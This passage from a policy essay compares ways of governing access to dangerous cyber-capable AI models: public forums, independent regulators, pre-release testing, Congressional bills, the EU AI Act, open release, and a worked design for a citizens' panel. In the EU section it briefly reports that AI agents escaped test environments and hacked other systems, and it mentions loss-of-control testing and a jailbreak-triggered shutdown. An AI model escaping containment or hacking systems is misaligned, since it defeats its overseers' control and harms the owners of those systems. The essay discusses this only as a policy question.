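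A company's forum may also make people more favourable to its industry. Stanford's figures cover ten national groups in Meta's forums between 2023 and 2025. In all ten, the share who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose during the forum, by 1 to 12 percentage points. Participants may simply have learned about uses of AI they had not known of, and these figures do not subtract changes in the control groups. One in five Americans in the wearables forum thought the discussion software sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. In the same forum, support for companies deciding how people use the glasses rose from 23% to 34% for workplaces and schools, and from 15% to 20% for public places in an imagined future where the glasses are common. It barely changed for private settings or for public places today, and in every setting more people opposed the idea than supported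 it.

### When the company can ignore the answer

Sometimes a company is right to reject what participants want. OpenAI noted that people judged each response in isolation and might, for example, approve of erotica without considering children's safety. Its reviewers also considered whether a permissive rule would enable mass manipulation, a risk that participants were unlikely to notice while ranking four answers to one prompt. A public input exercise on who may use dangerous capabilities would have the same problem, since a rule that seems fair for one applicant may give a criminal access when thousands apply.

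If participants miss something important, the company can put the problem to them and ask again. Deciding alone would also let it dismiss an inconvenient result as impractical. OpenAI's published account at least lets outsiders check for this. When a company says only that the results inform its thinking, outsiders can't tell whether the public's views changed what it did.

Taking part seems to raise people's confidence in public input. Two of OpenAI's grant teams found that participants became more likely to think the public could help guide how AI behaves, and 87% of Americans in the wearables forum said the event was valuable. Neither result covers the millions of people who were not invited. They would have to accept a decision because strangers had discussed it, and they have less reason to do so if the company could ignore the strangers' conclusions.

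## Proposals for putting access decisions under public control

A company that consults the public can still ignore the answer. Several proposals would instead give part of the decision to an institution outside the company. The most detailed proposals deal mainly with whether to restrict a model at all, and leave the company to decide which kinds of user qualify and which applicants pass.

The proposals also differ in how much direct power they give the public. A five-point scale makes them easier to compare:

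- 0: the public has no direct part in the decision.
- 1: the decision-maker asks for the public's views.
- 2: the decision-maker must also respond to those views with published reasons.
- 3: the public's decision takes effect, within limits set by law.
- 4: the public also chooses which questions to decide.

Meta's forums score 1. OpenAI's collective alignment exercise came close to 2 because the company published the changes it rejected, but it was not required to do so. The scale leaves out elections. Voters choose the politicians who appoint regulators, but they cannot use a vote for a member of Congress to specify whether a water company should get a hacking tool before a bank does.

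### A regulator with its own criteria

An independent regulator with legal power over access would be the most direct replacement for company discretion. The regulator would write the criteria for access, and developers would have to use them to justify their choice of users. A government testing institute would have the right to examine the most capable models. If the institute found a model too dangerous, the regulator could block its general release until defenders had time to repair their systems.

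The developer would then apply a limit set by somebody else, like Shevlane's shopkeeper. Applicants could appeal a refusal to the regulator, which has no product to sell.

A regulator would still face the questions that made Project Glasswing controversial, such as whether to serve a cloud company or a small country's cyber agency first. Its decisions would carry more authority than a company's if a legislature had given it the job, but they might not reflect what the public wants. A regulator that published draft criteria and had to respond to comments would score 2, while one that consulted only developers and security agencies would score 0, however independent it was.

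### Testing models before release

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each called for compulsory outside testing of the most capable models, but they disagreed about what should happen when a model does badly.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, evaluate a model before its public release and recommend safeguards, without the power to stop the release. A developer that disagreed would only have to publish the findings and its response, and if CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

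In a critique also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that this requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead. She also questions OpenAI's plan for a market of private assessors. Because there are only about five leading developers, she argues, the government could assess them itself, which might be faster and would avoid having companies pay their own assessors.

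In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that the government be able to block or reverse the release of advanced AI models that fail safety tests. Qualified outsiders would test each model for four dangers: cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Amodei compares these models to aircraft, which the US Federal Aviation Administration must find safe before they can fly.

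Aviation regulators certify aircraft and license pilots. Amodei's proposal has an equivalent of aircraft certification but not of pilot licensing, and access decisions about particular users are much more like licensing pilots.

*Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) would let an agency act if a developer skipped the required evaluation, used an unqualified or conflicted evaluator, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. The agency could also act if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. Remedies would range from fines to limits on who may use a model already in service. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court or bar it from acting on its own view of the risk.

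Under the framework, the government would help developers with the other three choices rather than supervise them. It would work with them on vetting and identity checks so that they could give cyber capabilities to large numbers of defenders. Developers could share vetting practices with each other without legal risk, which might reduce the inconsistency between OpenAI's programme and Anthropic's. Outside organisations with privileged access would have to meet security standards, but no public body would decide which organisations should have that access.

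Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance. *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), from Fudan University in China, makes this argument, saying that a legal requirement for extensive safety testing would cost Anthropic little because it already pays for such testing, while start-ups and university laboratories would struggle. Much of this criticism does not apply to Anthropic's framework, which covers only developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, and so excludes universities and most start-ups. The criticism is stronger for a company that is about to cross the threshold and compete directly with Anthropic.

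### Two bills in Congress

The main AI safety bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists three Republican and two Democratic sponsors and shows the bill still in committee.

Under the proposal described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding. The Secretary would have to state the basis for each order and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Separately, the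 largest developers would have to hire evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department.

Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill's harm threshold was similar, but the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block anything. Evaluators would register with the department, and the developers they evaluated could pay them.

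Safety advocates objected that this was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, lists the main complaints:

- Evaluators could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks.
- The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. It would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would cause, with no matching instruction to weigh the harm of leaving it available.
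- The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe, even though the bill would override state laws that might have filled the gap.

The draft was also weaker than Anthropic's own framework, which had suggested licensing evaluators and assigning them at random in high-stakes cases. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the role of the courts. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". Mowshowitz replies that a catastrophe may be irreversible, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards.

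The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 in June gives both sides some support. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would have had to convince a judge that a jailbreak threatened mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, and on the public evidence they would probably have failed. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could have acted the same evening and kept the model offline for longer than the 18 days the real order lasted. But the Secretary would have had to give reasons and say what Anthropic must do to get the order lifted, which would have answered most of the questions members of Congress asked Lutnick.

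Neither bill would clearly have prevented a repeat. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's own process, but they could still cite other grounds, such as the danger of foreign military use. Cimino said that Anthropic's draft left export controls in place.

Anthropic promised to revise its draft, and on 30 November Amodei published five principles for legislation (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (凤凰网, 2026, in Chinese) lists them as internal risk assessments, compulsory tests and audits, employee-level access for evaluators, waiting periods to slow AI that improves itself, and the power to delay or block unsafe models. None of them addresses who should get access to a model that is too dangerous to release to everyone.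 Amodei now wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. The prospects for a law may improve when Democrats take control of Congress in January, though President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission already has powers of this kind. Since August 2026, The Next Web reported, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can use these powers to contest a company's judgement about how far to reduce a serious risk, but they do not provide the standard that Just Security found missing from the AI Act.

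They also do little for the European banks that spent the spring asking for Claude Mythos Preview. The Commission can take a model off the European market, but the banks wanted access to one that was not available there. The power to evaluate models would help them more, because European officials could use it to learn what an attacker might do and warn the banks. But it is uncertain whether that power covers a model that a developer keeps out of Europe, since the Act applies to models that companies place on the EU market.

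The Commission may soon test its powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing.

### Sharing the decision between countries

In his June essay, Amodei also proposes a coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips, deny them to adversaries, coordinate safety rules and help its members defend themselves with AI. Any country could join if it met the coalition's standards, including a ban on using AI for repression.

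The coalition's promise of mutual defence comes closest to a right of access. A member whose banks could not get a restricted model could at least complain to a treaty partner. But each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the United States could still issue an order like the one in June. Scholars at Fudan object that the coalition would revolve around the United States and its allies. They also note that Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons only for domestic use. China would start outside the coalition, which gives them a reason to dislike it, but someone in a non-aligned country such as Indonesia could make the same complaint.

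A body with real power over its members, like the multinational inspectorate that RAND's researchers described, would be more useful to foreign users but much harder to create, because states would have to accept its decisions about their own companies. Fathom's poll suggests that this loss of control would reduce American support for it.

### Who would make each choice

The table compares these proposals with a citizens' panel, which the worked example below describes in detail. The last column rates only how much direct power each one gives the public.

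| Proposal | Whether to restrict | Which kinds of user | Which applicants | Appeals by refused users | Public's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company acting alone | Company | Company | Company | Company, if anyone | 0 |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Company, after a government test | Company | Company | Not covered | 0 |
| Anthropic's framework | Company, unless an agency or court overrules it | Company, within security rules | Company | Not covered | 1 |
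| Anthropic's draft bill | Company, unless a court overrules it | Company | Company | Not covered | 0 |
| FRONTIER Act | Company, unless the Commerce Secretary overrules it | Company | Company | Not covered | 2 |
| EU AI Act | Company, unless the Commission overrules it | Company | Company | Not covered | 0 |
| Independent regulator | Regulator | Regulator | Company or regulator | Regulator | 0 to 2 |
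| Coalition of democracies | Each government | Each government | Not covered | Not covered | 0 |
| Citizens' panel with an independent body | Regulator | Panel | Independent body | Separate panel | 3 |

The FRONTIER Act scores 2 because officials would have to publish draft rules, take comments and respond to them. Those rules would include minimum standards for how developers decide on deployment, so a hospital association could ask for rules on access. Anthropic's framework scores 1 because the agency would take outside views when it reviewed which developers to cover. Companies with lawyers tend to submit more comments than hospital patients do, so a proposal that scores 2 can still leave out most of the public.

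### The case for having no gatekeeper

Some critics would reject every row of that table because they think anyone who controls access to powerful AI will hold too much power. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) gives the fullest version of this argument. It argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can build a computer that can't be used for blackmail. A regulator that insists on safety must therefore limit most people to a restricted service and deny them access to the model itself.

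The people who still have the full model then gain an advantage over everyone else. As AI improves, Howard expects ambitious people to seek jobs at the companies and agencies that control it, and unscrupulous people to steal it. A licensing board would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world". Howard would publish models openly, punish harmful uses, and require checks before anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. He expects that most people would use the models to create and protect, and that their combined expertise would help them find and counter threats.

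Public control does not fully answer this objection. Even if a citizens' panel chose the users, the developer's staff would still have the unrestricted model.

The Stimson Center also worries about concentrated power but takes a more moderate position. It expects open models to catch up soon whatever governments do, but accepts that temporarily restricting Mythos Preview may have been right.

The main reply is that equal access to a model does not protect everyone equally. A criminal can use a newly discovered flaw the day the model comes out. A hospital has to learn about the flaw, wait for a repair, test it and install it on machines that patients depend on. Howard's remedy of punishing harmful use works on people the police can reach, which leaves out many of the gangs that extort hospitals. Release is also irreversible, whereas a regulator that restricts a model needlessly can lift the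 restriction later.

Open models catch up quickly, which is a good argument for short restrictions rather than none. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) how far they trail the best closed models. On that estimate, an open model would have roughly matched Mythos Preview by November. Keeping that level of ability from the public in December would protect few people, but the restriction gave defenders half a year to make repairs. A restriction should therefore expire unless somebody can show that it still does some good. Expiry would also limit the concentration of power Howard fears, but it would not end it, because each new model gives its developer a new lead.

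### A worked design

Suppose a developer has a new model with strong hacking ability, and a regulator has decided it is too dangerous for general release. A legislature has already passed a law giving a citizens' panel the power to decide who qualifies for access. The details below are invented to show how such a system could work.

The organisers invite 10,000 people by lottery. About 500 accept, and a second lottery picks 100 of them to match the population on age, sex, region, education and attitude to AI. Matching gives some volunteers better odds than others. If half the population has no degree but only 150 of the volunteers lack one, those 150 compete for 50 places and each has a one in three chance, compared with one in seven for the 350 graduates competing for the other 50.

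Matching cannot correct for everything, since the 95% who did not accept may differ from those who did in ways nobody measured. Small groups can also be missing by chance. A group that makes up 1% of the population has a 37% chance of having no member on a panel of 100. Independent security researchers are much rarer than that, so the organisers would have to invite them as witnesses.

Panel members spend three weekends hearing from hospitals, banks, researchers, police and critics of the scheme, then set the eligibility criteria. They might give priority to organisations whose failure would endanger lives, let individuals qualify through past work instead of certificates, and forbid refusals based on nationality alone.

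They also decide which mistakes are worse. Take the earlier example of 100,000 applicants, 100 of them malicious, and suppose a stricter check would catch 95% of malicious applicants but refuse 15% of legitimate ones:

| | Malicious users admitted | Legitimate users refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original check | 10 | 4,995 |
| Stricter check | 5 | 14,985 |
| Difference | 5 fewer | 9,990 more |

The stricter check turns away about 2,000 more legitimate users for each additional malicious one it stops. Experts can estimate how much damage one attacker might do and how many flaws 2,000 defenders might repair, but they have no special authority to say how much risk to hospital patients is acceptable so that more researchers can work. The panel might choose the original check for analysing malware and the stricter one for attacking power grids.

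An independent body then applies the criteria and decides each case within five working days. It measures its error rates by submitting test applications, some from fictional criminals and some from genuine professionals. If 20 of 200 fictional criminals are approved, the true approval rate for applicants like them is probably between 6% and 14%. Real criminals may be more convincing than the invented ones, so this range probably understates how often they would be approved.

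A refused applicant is told why and can appeal to three people who work for neither the developer nor the independent body: a security specialist, a lawyer and a former member of a citizens' panel. Every quarter, the body publishes the number of applications, refusals and successful appeals by country and size of organisation.

### Which choices suit public deliberation

The second choice, which kinds of user qualify, is the best one for the public to make. It depends mostly on whose safety should come first, the panel can make it before anyone applies, and one set of criteria can cover several models. Martel and colleagues' results for large, informed juries also give some reason to expect that people would accept the panel's decision.

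A regulator whose decisions courts can review is better placed than a public panel to decide whether to restrict a particular model, because the decision may have to come within hours and rely on technical evidence that would help attackers if it leaked. The public could still help set the general threshold, because whether 50 deaths is the right figure is not a technical question.

Vetting individual applicants suits a panel even less. It involves private documents and thousands of similar cases that should be treated alike. A panel of 100 people voting on a named researcher could also easily be swayed by the researcher's nationality or manner. Appeals fall in between because they need legal and technical skill, but a lay member can ask whether a refusal makes sense to someone outside the security industry.

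### Speed and secrecy

A panel takes months to recruit, and competitors may match a new model before the panel finishes. The panel would have to set the criteria before the model exists. If a new model has an ability that the last panel did not consider, the regulator could apply temporary criteria for 90 days while it convenes a new panel.

Vetting could be a worse bottleneck. Reviewing 100,000 applications at half an hour each would take 50,000 hours, or a year's work for about 31 people. If they all arrived in the first month, the body would need about 375 people to keep up. It would have to automate the identity checks and put the rest in a queue. The order of the queue would in effect determine who could defend themselves first, so the panel should set that too.

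The panel can do most of its work without secret information. Its members don't need to see a working exploit to decide whether hospitals should get access before banks. Secrecy is a bigger problem when an intelligence agency says that firms in a certain country are unsafe and will not explain why. The panel could let security-cleared reviewers examine the evidence and report whether it supports the claim. British courts similarly use cleared lawyers to represent people who are not allowed to see the evidence against them. The panel would still be relying on the reviewers' judgement, and it should say so when it publishes its criteria.

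### Capture by industry or government

A panel is hard to lobby or bribe in advance because nobody knows who will be on it, and its members have no career in the industry to protect. The people who brief them are easier to influence. Only the developer fully knows what its model can do, and a presentation that dwelt on foreign hackers could lead the panel towards rules that favoured the developer's existing customers. Opposing witnesses should therefore check the briefing materials, and the panel should be able to call its own witnesses.

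The permanent staff are a bigger risk. Khan observes that a competent evaluator has to hire from the leading AI companies because hardly anyone else has the skills. She recommends recusal rules and cooling-off periods, and warns that whoever defines a benchmark defines what counts as dangerous. Under this design, a developer that helped write the test for "strong hacking ability" could keep its next model out of the system.

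A government could capture the body through appointments. An administration that disliked a company, as Trump's disliked Anthropic, might choose a director who would delay applications from that company's customers. Fixed terms would help, as would published waiting times, which would let outsiders see if one developer's applicants waited three times as long as another's. Neither measure would stop a government from using export controls to overrule the body.

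### People abroad

The design does least for people outside the United States. A panel that mirrors the American population contains no French hospital patients, though a French hospital could be the target of an attack or could be left exposed because it was refused access. American members might be generous to foreign applicants, but they could also put every American bank ahead of them.

The organisers could hold a second panel in countries that agree to take part, and require both panels to approve any rule that treats applicants differently by country. The American panel could not then give foreign applicants the lowest priority on its own. But if the panels disagreed, there might be no rule in place when a model arrived, so the law would need a default, such as reserving a fifth of early places for applicants abroad. Residents of countries that did not take part would still have no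 say, and they include many of the people with the fewest defences.

### Cost

The panel would cost less than the reviewers. Paying 100 people $200 a day for six days costs $120,000. Even if travel, facilitators and expert witnesses brought the total to $2 million, that would be a fiftieth of the roughly $100 million a year that Khan says an early draft of the House bill implied for CAISI. At $200,000 a year each, the 31 reviewers would cost about $6 million, or about $60 per application. Hiring security specialists who could earn far more at an AI company would raise that figure.

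Applicants should not have to pay, because a fee would deter small organisations and could give the body a reason to encourage applications. A levy on developers, paid into a common fund, would be better. Anthropic's framework similarly suggests pooled funding for evaluators, to keep them financially independent of any one developer.

### A competitor that stays out

If one developer joined voluntarily and another sold the same ability to anyone, a criminal refused by the first would go to the second. The first developer would lose customers and the public would gain little protection. A law could cover every large developer in the country, and the thresholds in Anthropic's framework or the FRONTIER Act would be a reasonable place to start.

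The regulator could not control foreign developers or published weights. It could check every three months whether an equally capable model was freely available and, if so, lift the restriction, since refusing a legitimate researcher would protect nobody once the researcher's opponents had the tool. The system would therefore control each level of capability for only a few months. Those months would be most useful if the first users repaired software that everyone else depends on, so the panel would have reason to favour applicants who will share their fixes.
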